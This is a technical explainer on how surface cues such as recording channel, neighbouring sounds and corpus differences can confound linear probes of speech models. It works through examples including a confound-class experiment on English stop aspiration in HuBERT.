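# Controlling for surface-cue confounds in linear probes of speech representations

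## Linear probes on speech models and how a surface cue can mislead them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the input. The network itself stays frozen during this training. If a probe can identify which sound a speaker has just made from a speech model's activity alone, in recordings not used to train the probe, then the activity carries information correlated with that sound. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, dates the earliest examples to 2015, in work on word vectors. Researchers have since applied probes to models of text, images and speech.

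"Information that goes with that sound" is a weaker finding than it looks, because in almost any collection of recordings, simpler features of the input accompany the property the researcher hopes to find (the target property). These simpler features, called surface cues, include the neighbouring sound, the loudness, the word, the voice and the microphone. A surface cue is a confound if it could explain the probe's score without the target property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical probe that recovers grammatical category (noun, verb and so on) with 85% accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be recovering the identity of the word, with the category as a by-product.

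A probe may decode a property that the network doesn't use. A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's representations, and used if changing it in those representations changes what the model does. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) notes that a successful probe "can use a correlate that the base model ignores". Most of what follows concerns only what the probe has decoded.

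### From a recording to vectors

A self-supervised speech model learns from audio without transcripts by filling in hidden stretches of a recording from the rest. The two most prominent in the probing literature are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. During training, wav2vec 2.0 picks the true content of a hidden stretch out of a set of decoys, while HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to.

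Both turn sound into vectors in much the same way. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) passes the raw waveform, sampled 16,000 times a second, through seven layers of short sliding filters. Their step sizes multiply to 320 samples, so a new vector comes out about every 20 milliseconds. Each of these vectors, or frames, depends on 400 samples, which is 25 milliseconds of sound. Another filter, 128 frames wide, then adds information about order. In the smaller of the two published versions, the frames then pass through twelve Transformer layers, where each frame's vector can depend on every other frame of the recording. Each layer outputs 768 numbers per frame. One second of speech therefore yields about 49 vectors at each of the twelve layers, and each vector is a representation of the sound at that moment.

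Researchers usually want to study units longer than a frame, such as phones and phonemes. A phone is a speech sound as someone pronounces it. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words, and it may cover several phones. Most Americans pronounce the t of "tea" as a crisp [t] but the t of "water" as a quick tap of the tongue, closer to a d. These two phones belong to the same phoneme because saying "water" with a crisp [t] sounds careful or British but doesn't make it another word. Replacing the t of "tea" with a k makes it "key", so t and k belong to different phonemes.

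To label each frame with a phone, the researcher needs recordings marked with the start and end times of each phone. The usual choice is TIMIT, a corpus of 6,300 read sentences from 630 American speakers. Its makers labelled the phones by hand, aligned them to the sound automatically and then corrected the boundaries by hand (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*). A vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds spans about five frames. The researcher can average the vectors for those frames (mean pooling) or keep only the middle one (centre pooling), and can do the same for whole words.

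Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, compared using the middle frame of a sound with averaging its frames on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related model, WavLM. They tested whether vector arithmetic reflects the structure of speech sounds, so that [b] minus [d] plus [t] lands near [p]. The middle frame did about as well as the average, and often better, so a single frame near the centre of a sound contains most of what this test can detect.

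### Fitting and testing the probe

The probe itself is usually multinomial logistic regression. For a representation $h$ and $K$ possible labels, it holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ per label, and computes the probability of label $k$ with the softmax formula:

$$P(y=k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations. The exponentials make the scores positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Fitting chooses the weights that give the correct labels of the training items the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. With two labels, the formula reduces to a single weighted sum, in which a positive weight on an activation counts as evidence for one label and a negative weight as evidence for the other (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and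 Text Classification*). A probe for 38 phonemes on 768 activations has about 29,000 weights. Because the scores are weighted sums, the probe's boundaries between labels in the space of vectors are always flat.

The researcher then scores the probe on held-out data. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used the standard TIMIT split of 3,696 training and 1,344 test utterances. They probed every layer of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at many points during training. Their main probes had one small hidden layer, and they repeated the phoneme test with probes that had none. With both kinds of probe, the best layer was layer 5 at the end of HuBERT's first training stage and layer 9 in its second. With the hidden layer, the best phoneme score (F1 averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.18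 after 100 training steps. By the end of training, it reached 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0.

Testing a probe on held-out data guards against memorisation of the training items. In tests of pitch and word stress, a probe can also exploit the habits of speakers in its training data, so Tanibata and colleagues kept some speakers out of training altogether. Neither kind of split protects against a surface cue that accompanies the target in both the training and test data. If every laughing recording in a corpus comes from one microphone, a probe can use traces of that microphone to identify laughter in both sets, which raises the held-out score along with the training score. In Belinkov's formal account, a probe's score depends not only on the model but also on the probe and the data used to train each.

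Speech representations also contain many surface cues that a probe can pick up. Shen and colleagues used linear probes on single frames of wav2vec 2.0 to recover the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with all classes weighted equally. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. But they show that a vector for 20 milliseconds of speech contains considerable information about the speaker, whatever property the researcher intends to probe.

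### A probe that succeeds on the wrong feature

To illustrate this failure, suppose a representation has just two numbers, and a probe must use them to tell "b" from "p". The first number, $x_1$, encodes the target property imperfectly. It is +1 for 80% of the b's and −1 for 80% of the p's. The second, $x_2$, encodes only the recording level, and is +1 when the recording is loud and −1 when it is quiet. By an accident of data collection, 95% of the b's come from loud recordings and 95% of the p's from quiet ones. The two numbers vary independently within each class, and the classes are equally common.

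The mean of $x_1$ is 0.6 for b and −0.6 for p, a difference of 1.2. The mean of $x_2$ is 0.9 for b and −0.9 for p, a difference of 1.8. For features of this kind, logistic regression has an exact solution in which the weight on each feature is the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. The weights are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the target ($x_1$) and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the cue ($x_2$).

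| $x_1$ (target) | $x_2$ (cue) | Score | Answer | Share of b's in training | Share of b's when the cue is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4.33 | b | 76% | 40% |
| −1 | +1 | 1.56 | b | 19% | 10% |
| +1 | −1 | −1.56 | p | 4% | 40% |
| −1 | −1 | −4.33 | p | 1% | 10% |

The probe's answer follows the cue in every row. The target's weight affects the probe's confidence but is never enough to override the recording level. The probe is right 95% of the time on training data and on any held-out data from the same source. If the correlation is removed, so that b's and p's are equally likely to be loud, accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance, even though a probe on $x_1$ alone would still score 80%. If the correlation reverses, so that 95% of the b's are quiet, accuracy falls to 5%.

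In the scrambled test, the AUC, which is the chance that a random b scores higher than a random p, is 0.65, because the small weight on the target still moves the scores in the right direction. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the scores contained no information about the consonant.

If $x_1$ is instead pure noise, the representation contains nothing about b and p. The weight on $x_1$ goes to zero, the cue keeps its weight of 2.94, and the probe still scores 95%. The original score is therefore the same whether or not the representation contains the target property.

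The example depends on $x_1$ being unreliable. If $x_1$ always agreed with the label, the 5% of training items in which the cue is wrong would push the fit towards $x_1$, given enough of them. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't mislead the probe by itself, but it does when the cue is easier to read than the target.

"Easier to read" has a geometric side as well, which the example hides by giving both numbers the same size. Real activations differ greatly in size. A penalty on large weights makes a feature that moves the activations a long way cheap to use, because a small weight on it already changes the score. Take the extreme case, where target and cue coincide perfectly in training. Let $d_T$ be the shift in the representation that the target makes, and $d_C$ the shift that the cue makes. A strongly penalised probe points roughly along the difference between the class means,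 which is $d_T + d_C$. Give it a conflicting item, with the target of one class and the cue of the other. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, that item sits at $(d_T - d_C)/2$, and its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d_T - d_C)\cdot(d_T + d_C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert d_T\rVert^2 - \lVert d_C\rVert^2\right)$$

The cross terms cancel, so the sign of the score depends only on which shift is longer. If the cue moves the vector three units and the target moves it one, the score is (1 − 9)/2 = −4, and the probe classifies the item by the cue.

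Researchers have run this contest between features on a small text model, Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote passages that combined two binary features and trained a classifier to separate two of the four combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code, to see which feature it had learned. From 37 features they built 663 pairs and ran each pair in both directions. One number per feature, which they call feature strength, predicts most of the outcomes. For linear probes, these strengths correctly predicted the winning feature in 96.5% of pairs not used to compute them. A feature's strength for a probe was approximately the size of the shift it makes in the averaged activations, as expected from the geometry.

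The language of a passage and the replacement of letters by digits were among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is discouraging for anyone probing for a subtle feature. Adding an instruction before the text that named the intended feature hardly changed what the probe learned, and making the losing feature more intense changed the winner in only one of 663 contests. Counterexamples did help, and their absolute number mattered more than their proportion. The experiments used text, mostly with features that coincided perfectly, so the percentages do not carry over to speech, but the geometric argument does because it assumes nothing about what the vectors encode. Before trusting a probe for a fine phonetic distinction, it is worth asking what else differs between the two classes and how far that difference moves the vector.

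### How a cue gets into a speech vector

Some surface cues are already in the audio. Speakers overlap neighbouring sounds, which phoneticians call coarticulation. In "two", for example, the lips round for the vowel while the tongue is still making the t, so that t differs audibly from the t of "tea". Coarticulation leaves a trace of each sound in its neighbours, and *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (2024) raises the possibility that this makes neighbouring phones impossible to disentangle completely in a representation. A neighbour's trace becomes a confound when the neighbour predicts the label. This is common because languages allow only some sequences of sounds, and because a neighbour can change how a sound is pronounced, as [s] does to a following p, t or k in English.

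Dividing the audio into frames also mixes in a little of the neighbouring sounds. Frames start every 20 milliseconds but cover 25, so adjacent frames share 5 milliseconds of audio. Phone boundaries can also fall inside a frame, so a frame labelled "t" may contain the start of the next vowel. In a sound that lasts only three frames, the first and last can both straddle a boundary. Averaging over the sound includes those edge frames. Taking only the centre frame avoids them, and would nearly solve the problem if the model processed only 25 milliseconds at a time.

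Self-supervised models use audio from much further away, because what comes before and after a hidden stretch helps them fill it in during training. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how much surrounding audio influences each frame's representation. In one method, they cut HuBERT's input down to a window around each frame and observed how the output changed. In the other, they computed how sensitive each output vector is to small changes at each moment of the input. HuBERT used about two seconds of audio on either side of the frame. The audio at the frame itself has by far the most influence, and influence falls off steeply and about equally in both directions. In the three trained models they examined, the share of influence from audio outside the frame grows from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levels off.

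This growth complicates a common interpretation of probe results. Phone probes tend to improve from the early layers to the middle ones, and researchers often take this as a sign that an abstract category is emerging. Meng and colleagues found that layers which mix in more context also give lower phone error rates. This pattern would appear whether the model used context to identify the sound or the probe used context to predict the label.

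Choi and colleagues studied how a frame represents neighbouring phones. For voicing, they averaged the middle frames of phones that followed a voiced phone (made with vibrating vocal folds, like b) and subtracted the average for phones that followed a voiceless one (like p). The resulting vector represents the previous phone's voicing in the current frame. They built such vectors for eight features and five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead. Vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles, and they grew shorter with distance from the current phone. In the arithmetic test, a single frame also supported analogies about the phones immediately before and after the current one, most clearly in later layers.

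If the neighbour's voicing has its own direction, a linear probe can read it cleanly while ignoring the current sound. Centre pooling does not prevent this, since the frames analysed here were all centre frames. The separation may also make it possible to remove information about the neighbour's voicing without destroying the target information. However, the directions are only approximately at right angles, and this holds between averages, so it does not guarantee that the two kinds of information are separate in every item of a particular dataset.

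### Labels that coincide with the recording

The remaining cues come from differences in how the examples of each class were collected, rather than from phonetics. One class may have been recorded in a different place, from different people or with different equipment. Similarly, a probe on a text model can pick up the format of a dataset.

Clinical speech research has the starkest cases. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), a classifier separated patients from healthy speakers in the Pitt corpus, a standard English collection, with 87.6% accuracy from recordings that contained only silence. On silent audio from a Mandarin collection the same kind of classifier scored about 50%. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact watching its questioner.)

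Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, extended the test to five more corpora. They removed everything that a speech detector recognised as speech, joined the remaining silence and classified it. Their classifier, gradient boosting, can draw curved boundaries, so the scores show what information is present but not whether a linear probe would find it. With wav2vec 2.0 vectors, silence gave an F1 score of 0.90 for dysarthria (a disorder of speech muscle control) in the TORGO corpus, against 0.87 for the full recordings. In UCLASS, a corpus in which every speaker stutters, they classified the place of recording from silence with an F1 of 0.89.

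The pattern varied across datasets. For Parkinson's disease in MDVR-KCL, the scores were 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings. In Neurovoz, whose creators report using the same equipment and surroundings for every participant, they were 0.65 and 0.75. TORGO also has only fifteen speakers, so a 20% test set contains about three people and single scores deserve little weight. Still, silence cannot contain slurred consonants, so a classifier that does as well on silence as on full recordings gives no evidence that it used the speech.

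Recording level was a likely confound in the TORGO result. When Jouaiti and Ma examined which acoustic measurements drove that result, the most important ones related to loudness, which depends on the microphone's distance and gain as well as on the speaker. After they set all recordings to the same level, the classifier still reached 0.83, now relying mainly on the variability of a vocal resonance and of the spectrum. These measurements may reflect the disorder or another surface cue, and equalising the recording level does not show which.

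### Laughter, emotion and accent in a text-to-speech model

In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues report almost perfect scores for linear probes on CosyVoice3, a system that generates speech with a language model. The model receives text and a voice sample, which a converter first turns into discrete tokens at 25 per second. They trained logistic-regression probes on the activations at the sample's last token, with one probe for laughter, one for each of four emotions and one for each of eleven accents.

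| Mean AUC of probes on raw activations | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 0.885 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Emotion (four probes) | 0.966 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accent (eleven probes) | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Koriagin and colleagues conclude that laughter, emotion and accent are all linearly decodable early in the network. However, the neutral clips that serve as the opposite class in every probe come from the Emilia-Yodas corpus, while the 500 laughing clips come from VocalSound, the emotional clips from ESD and the accented clips from VCTK. Every probe could therefore reach a perfect score by using differences in microphone, room, speaking style or voices to distinguish the corpora.

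The authors drew the text that accompanies the clips from one shared pool of 500 transcripts so that the wording could not give away the class. They scaled the activations using training data only and averaged the scores over five held-out folds. They also restricted the neutral clips to lengths of 2 to 20 seconds and to a minimum score on an automatic measure of audio quality. They describe these filters only for the neutral clips, so the filters do not match the classes to each other and might even increase the differences between them. The paper reports no control for corpus or recording channel. It does note that the Welsh and New Zealand accents have a single speaker each, so those probes partly measure speaker identity.

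It is unknown how much of the score comes from the corpus. Converting the audio to tokens probably discards some information about the recording channel, which would leave the probes fewer surface cues to use than the raw waveform contains. Laughter also sounds so unlike neutral speech that a probe could well separate the two without relying on corpus differences. Accent is more doubtful, because accents differ more subtly than collections of recordings do, and a probe tends to rely on whatever changes the vector most.

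The same paper also provides stronger evidence of a different kind, from an experiment on the model's generated speech. It breaks the activations down into about 16,000 sparse features, turns individual features up or down during generation and measures the resulting speech. Raising one feature increased the average probability of laughter, according to an external detector, from 0.015 to 0.791. That feature affects laughter in the output regardless of which corpus the recordings came from. The result does not show that the probes had found laughter, because the intervention changed a selected feature, not the direction a probe had learned. Comparing classes within one corpus, such as angry and happy speech from ESD or one VCTK accent and the other ten, would test the probes more directly. The accents would still differ in speaker, and no choice of negatives can fix that for Welsh and New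 Zealand English.

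## Adding a confound class: the English aspiration experiment

Recording both classes in the same way removes differences between microphones or corpora, but a cue that comes from the language is harder to remove. English has no native words that begin with [sb], so an [s] at the start of a word rules out /b/ as the next consonant. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, faced this problem when they tested whether HuBERT represents phonemes as well as phones. They added a confound class, an extra class of inputs that carry the surface cue but lack the target property, and required the probe to distinguish that class too.

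### Peak, speak and beak

The experiment relies on how English speakers pronounce stops, the consonants that briefly block the airflow (p, t, k, b, d and g). They say the p of "peak" with a puff of air before the vowel, called aspiration, and phoneticians write this p as [pʰ]. The p of "speak" and the b of "beak" have no such puff. At the start of a word, the vocal folds also often don't vibrate while a b blocks the airflow. So the p of "speak" sounds much like the b of "beak", although English spelling and most linguists group it with the p of "peak".

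The usual measure of aspiration is voice onset time (VOT), the time from the stop's release to the start of vocal-fold vibration in the vowel. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš 2020) reports average VOTs in the TIMIT corpus of 49.6 milliseconds for word-initial p and 19.4 for p after [s]. The averages are 55.2 and 25.6 for t, and 67.5 and 30.1 for k. In the studies that *The phonological status of English oral stops after tautosyllabic /s/* (Monpeán González 2006) reviews, word-initial b, d and g have about the same VOT as the stops after [s], between 10 and 40 milliseconds.

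Listeners hear the similarity. In a tape-splicing experiment, Reeds and Wang (1961) found that people identify the stops after [s] with b, d and g. Monpeán González describes several experiments of this kind, in which most listeners heard "spy", "store" and "scold" as "by", "door" and "gold" once the [s] was removed. Some children who haven't yet learned standard spelling write "sbek" for "speak" and "sgie" for "sky".

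Linguists disagree about whether the stop in "spit" is a /p/, because English never uses the difference between /p/ and /b/ after a word-initial [s]. (Slashes mark phonemes and square brackets mark phones.) "Pit" contrasts with "bit", but "spit" has no partner "sbit". Linguists call this neutralisation. Monpeán González counts four main views on how to classify the stop, among them that it is a /p/, that it is a /b/, and that it belongs to a third category. His own experiment, in which native speakers sorted words by their sounds, supported classifying it as /p/. In an older experiment that he cites, listeners labelled a syllable with a VOT of 10 milliseconds as "ba", but the same listeners heard a /p/ when the experimenters put the noise of an [s] in front of it.

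### Two tasks and a shortcut

Martin and colleagues trained one probe to group the three words by phoneme and another to group them by phone. The phonemic probe must put the p's of "peak" and "speak" in one class and the b of "beak" in the other. The phonetic probe must separate the aspirated p of "peak" from the unaspirated stops of "speak" and "beak". Each probe receives only the average of the consonant's frame vectors.

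Every /p/ in the data is either aspirated or comes directly after [s], and no /b/ is aspirated or follows [s]. A probe that could detect those two cues would sort the items perfectly without any phoneme category. The phonemic probe could therefore do well even if HuBERT represented only how a consonant sounds, in which case "speak" and "beak" would lie close together and one might expect only the phonetic probe to do well.

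Martin and colleagues note that the vector for a stop probably contains a trace of the preceding [s], through coarticulation, frames that straddle the boundary and the model's use of context. Choi and colleagues computed directions for neighbouring phones, including one for stridency, the hissing quality of sounds like [s]. In WavLM's last layer, evidence for a phone as the current one gives way to evidence for it as the previous one almost exactly at the hand-marked phone boundary. A linear probe can therefore detect throughout the stop that the previous sound was a hiss, using a feature separate from the stop's own.

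### The third class

The confound class removes the simplest form of the shortcut. For the labial task (p and b, made with the lips), the published table defines this class as #s{k,t,l,m,n,w}V, where # is the start of a word and V is any vowel. It contains the consonants after [s] in words such as "skill", "still", "slip", "smell", "snip" and "swim".

| Task | Class 1 | Class 2 | Confound class |
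|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemic | *p*eak, s*p*eak | *b*eak | s*k*ill, s*t*ill, s*l*ip, s*m*ell, s*n*ip, s*w*im |
| Phonetic | *p*eak | s*p*eak, *b*eak | s*k*ill, s*t*ill, s*l*ip, s*m*ell, s*n*ip, s*w*im |

The probe learns all three classes together and outputs one score per class. A probe that assigned every consonant after [s] to class 1 would now get "speak" right and "skill" wrong. Martin and colleagues conclude that this rules out a strategy that relies only on the presence of [s].

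They ran the same experiment at two other places in the mouth, with "t", "st" and "d" and with "k", "sk" and "g", and averaged the results over all three. The table shows only the labial case. The other two cases need a different confound class, because "t" or "k" is part of the target.

### Recordings, models and scoring

The recordings came from the Massive Auditory Lexical Decision database (MALD), which contains 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented ones, each spoken in isolation. *The processing of pseudoword form and meaning in production and comprehension* reports that a single male speaker of Canadian English read the real words once each from their normal spelling. He read the invented words at least three times each from phonetic script, and the database's makers kept the most fluent version. Because the speaker and procedure were the same throughout, voice and microphone cannot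 serve as cues, but any peculiarity of his pronunciation affects the whole experiment.

Martin and colleagues compared three versions of HuBERT with the same architecture of seven convolutional layers (sliding filters that process the waveform) and twelve Transformer layers. One was trained on LibriSpeech recordings of read English, another was trained on AudioSet clips without speech, and the third was left untrained with random weights. The untrained version shows how much a probe can get from the architecture alone, and the version trained on other sounds shows what learning from audio in general contributes. The team also used log-mel features, a standard description of sound as the energy in 80 frequency bands, as a baseline.

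They fitted a separate probe to every layer of every model and tested it by nested ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the items into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. A second loop within the training data chose the strength of the penalty on large weights. The score is the average ROC/AUC over the three pairs of classes, weighted by how common the classes are, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

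### Results with the full representations

In all three models, both probes score near chance in the first convolutional layer and reach high scores within the next few. Scores then dip at the end of the convolutional layers. They return to nearly the maximum in the Transformer layers of the two trained models, declining slightly in the last layers of the model trained on non-speech audio. Scores are far lower in the untrained model's Transformer layers, though still above chance. Martin and colleagues plot these scores as curves but give no table of values.

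They conclude that HuBERT robustly represents both phones and phonemes, and that both kinds of representation appear before the first Transformer layer. The gap between the trained and untrained models shows that training makes the distinctions easier to read in the Transformer layers. However, a model trained on sounds other than speech also reaches the ceiling. It could not have learned which English sounds distinguish words, so a model can score near-perfectly on the phonemic task without having learned this.

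The early rise also has a less abstract explanation. A vector from the last convolutional layer depends on only about 25 milliseconds of audio, and vectors from earlier layers depend on less. The difference between "speak" and "beak" in these layers must therefore come from the sound of the stop itself or from the frames at its edges, which the average includes.

Recording words in isolation may add another cue. A voiceless stop such as p begins with silence while the airflow is blocked. In "peak", this silence runs into the silence before the word, so a human or automatic labeller has to guess where the p starts, whereas in "speak" the end of the s marks the start clearly. The labelled p's may therefore contain different proportions of silence in the two words, and averaging over frames would preserve that difference. Martin and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

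### Control tests and smaller representations

Scores near the ceiling can hide differences between models. A vector with hundreds of numbers may also contain information above the phoneme level, such as word identity. To deal with both problems, Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment using only the main principal components of each representation, the directions along which the vectors vary most.

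They chose the number of components using four control tests rather than the aspiration scores, because picking the number that gave the best phonemic score would have been circular. A phonological representation should pass the two positive controls, which are telling consonants from vowels and telling vowels with primary stress from unstressed ones. It should fail the two negative controls, in which the probe predicts from a vowel's vector whether the sound four positions earlier, or four positions later, was a consonant or a vowel.

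Let $h^d_\ell$ be the representation at layer $\ell$, reduced to $d$ components. With $P_1$ and $P_2$ as the held-out AUCs on the positive controls and $N_1$ and $N_2$ as those on the negative ones, the control score for a model is

$$S^d(h) = \sum_{\ell}\left(P_1(h^d_\ell) + P_2(h^d_\ell) - N_1(h^d_\ell) - N_2(h^d_\ell)\right)$$

and the chosen size is the one with the highest score:

$$d^*(h) = \underset{d \in \{2^1, 2^2, \dots, D\}}{\arg\max}\; S^d(h)$$

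where $D$ is the full size. A layer that is perfect on the positive controls and at chance on the negative ones adds 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum. If the probe can also read the distant sounds perfectly, the layer adds nothing. The formula therefore favours a representation just large enough to identify broad sound categories but too small to retain distant context.

The procedure selected 16 components for the speech-trained and untrained models and 8 for the model trained on non-speech audio. It kept all 80 dimensions of the log-mel features, which do badly on the positive controls, so reducing them did not improve the control score. At the chosen sizes, all three HuBERT models did well on the positive controls and poorly on the negative ones. Performance on the control tests jumped at the last convolutional layer, where the aspiration scores had dipped. Martin and colleagues interpret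 this as a trade-off in which the layer gains broad categories but loses fine distinctions.

On the reduced representations, the aspiration probes no longer reached ceiling performance, and the speech-trained model clearly outperformed the other two. Its next-to-last convolutional layer matched the log-mel features, and later layers exceeded them. In the late convolutional and early Transformer layers, the model scored higher on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one. In higher layers, its phonetic scores gradually rose relative to its phonemic scores, perhaps because HuBERT is trained to predict short hidden frames, for which the exact sound is more useful than the phoneme.

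These results are better evidence than the full-size scores that training on speech matters. Sixteen directions separate the classes fairly well in the speech-trained model, and an untrained model of the same size does worse. But the reduction gives little protection against the [s] cue. The negative controls test for a sound four positions away, whereas the [s] comes right before the stop. Nearby sounds leave larger traces than distant ones, and principal components capture the largest variation, so a reduction that removes information about distant sounds could easily leave the previous sound readable. A negative control on the sound just before the stop would have tested this.

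### Unexpected results

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that confounds may remain and report two unexpected results. In the aspiration test, the untrained model and the model trained on non-speech audio did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one. The team had predicted the opposite, because the similarity between the stops of "speak" and "beak" should be visible in the raw acoustics. They were also surprised that the reduced speech-trained model improved on the phonetic task relative to the phonemic one at higher Transformer layers.

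The first surprise is more damaging because an untrained network has no phoneme categories, so its advantage on the phonemic task must come from the sound, the data or the scoring method. The speech-trained model was tested on the same recordings with the same probes and may have had the same advantage. Its lead on the phonemic task in the middle layers is therefore evidence of phoneme categories only if it exceeds the untrained model's lead at comparable layers.

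Martin and colleagues suggest that the speaker may have pronounced the stops in "speak" and "beak" with noticeably different voice onset times. The unaspirated class in the phonetic task would then contain two kinds of sound, which would make it harder to learn. They recommend repeating the experiment with many speakers.

Pitch is another possible explanation, which Martin and colleagues do not discuss. Monpeán González cites measurements in which the pitch contours after the stops of "peak" and "speak" were nearly identical, and higher than after a word-initial b. If the vector for the stop encodes some of this difference, pitch separates "beak" from both other words and so helps with every comparison in the phonemic task. In the phonetic task, it helps to separate "peak" from "beak" but not "peak" from "speak". Pitch would therefore make the phonemic task easier than the phonetic one in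 any model, trained or not. Martin and colleagues cite Dmitrieva, Llanos and colleagues (2015) for the similarity between "speak" and "beak", but that article is about this pitch cue. Its title states that phonological status, not voice onset time, determines the cue in English and Spanish.

Pitch is an unusual confound, though, because it may be part of how speakers signal the phoneme. A probe that relied on it would be detecting an acoustic cue to the category rather than an accidental correlation in the data, but it would not be detecting the abstract category itself.

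A trace of [s] does not explain the phonemic advantage as easily. It separates "speak" from "beak" in one task and "speak" from "peak" in the other. If the trace is strong, the "speak" items become easy in both tasks, and the remaining difficulty is telling "peak" from "beak". The two tasks should then be about equally hard, apart from the effect of class sizes, since the "speak" items join a different partner in each task and the score is weighted by class frequency. Martin and colleagues also found roughly equal scores overall. In their abstract, they credit HuBERT with a compact subspace for abstract phonological distinctions, but in their conclusion they more cautiously take the lack of a marked difference between the two tasks as a sign that confounds are complicating the probes.

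### A combination of cues that passes the test

Does the third class actually force the probe to find the phoneme? The following analysis goes beyond what Martin and colleagues discuss, and it shows that the answer is no. Describe each consonant by three yes-or-no cues. Let $s$ be 1 if it comes directly after [s], $a$ be 1 if it is aspirated, and $t$ be 1 if it is the kind of stop under study, here a p or b sound. None of the three says which phoneme it belongs to. Now give the classes these scores:

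- class 1, /p/: $2s + 2a$
- class 2, /b/: $1$
- confound class: $2s + 1 - 2t$

| Consonant in | $s$ | $a$ | $t$ | /p/ score | /b/ score | Confound score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peak | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | /p/ |
| speak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | /p/ |
| beak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | /b/ |
| skill | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | confound |

The probe classifies all four types correctly, so the AUC for every pair of classes is 1. For each type, the correct class scores at least one point higher than any other. Multiplying all the weights by ten increases this margin to at least ten points and raises the probability of the correct class above 99.9%.

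With the third class added, the probe has to use $t$ as well as $s$ and $a$, because the stops of "speak" and "skill" both have $s = 1$ and $a = 0$, and no probe could separate them from those two values alone. But $t$ has the same value in "peak", "speak" and "beak", so it doesn't help the probe choose between /p/ and /b/. That choice still depends on the difference between the first two scores, $2s + 2a - 1$, which is the original shortcut.

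Compare this with a probe that does read a phoneme category. Let $q$ be 1 for the voiceless phonemes /p/, /t/ and /k/ and 0 for everything else, and use the scores $2q$, $1$ and $3 - 4t$. This probe also gets everything right:

- "peak" and "speak" score 2, 1 and −1.
- "beak" scores 0, 1 and −1.
- "skill" scores 2, 1 and 3.

It also needs $t$, because the k of "skill" is voiceless, like the p of "speak". Since a probe that uses the phoneme and a probe that uses the shortcut both need $t$, adding the confound class does not distinguish them. To do that, a researcher needs to test on items that the two probes would classify differently, such as "speak" after training on "peak" and "beak".

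The result is the same if we split $t$, which combines two properties (made with the lips, and a stop), into two cues. Let $L$ be 1 for consonants made with the lips and $O$ be 1 for stops, not counting nasals such as m. The confound score $2s + 3 - 2L - 2O$ is then 1 for "speak", 3 for "skill", "still", "smell" and "swim", and 5 for "slip" and "snip". The /p/ score is 2 for all of these words. For "peak" and "beak", the confound score is −1, as before.

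The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers either. Suppose some weighted sum of the activations, $g$, is positive for all confound items and negative for all the others. Take any probe that separates the first two classes, by whatever means, and add a third score equal to $g$ multiplied by a large number. The third score is the highest on confound items and the lowest on all other items, so the probe separates the first two classes exactly as before. A confound class can restrict how the probe separates the main classes only if no such $g$ exists. Such a $g$ very probably does exist in a representation from which place and manner of articulation are easy to read. The control is therefore weakest in the richest representations, where probes score highest. Penalizing large weights discourages this kind of third score and may shift the fitted solution somewhat, but it doesn't rule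 out the shortcut.

Such a solution was available from the start for a geometric reason. If the stops of "peak", "speak" and "beak" form three tight clusters of points that don't lie on one line, a flat boundary can separate any one cluster from the other two. A linear probe can therefore learn the phonemic grouping, the phonetic grouping or the grouping "after [s] or not". A flat boundary can also produce any grouping of four clusters that don't lie in one plane, and the four combinations of $s$, $a$ and $t$ in the table don't. A high score on the phonemic task thus shows that the types of consonant are distinct in the representation, but not that the representation groups the stops of "peak" and "speak" together.

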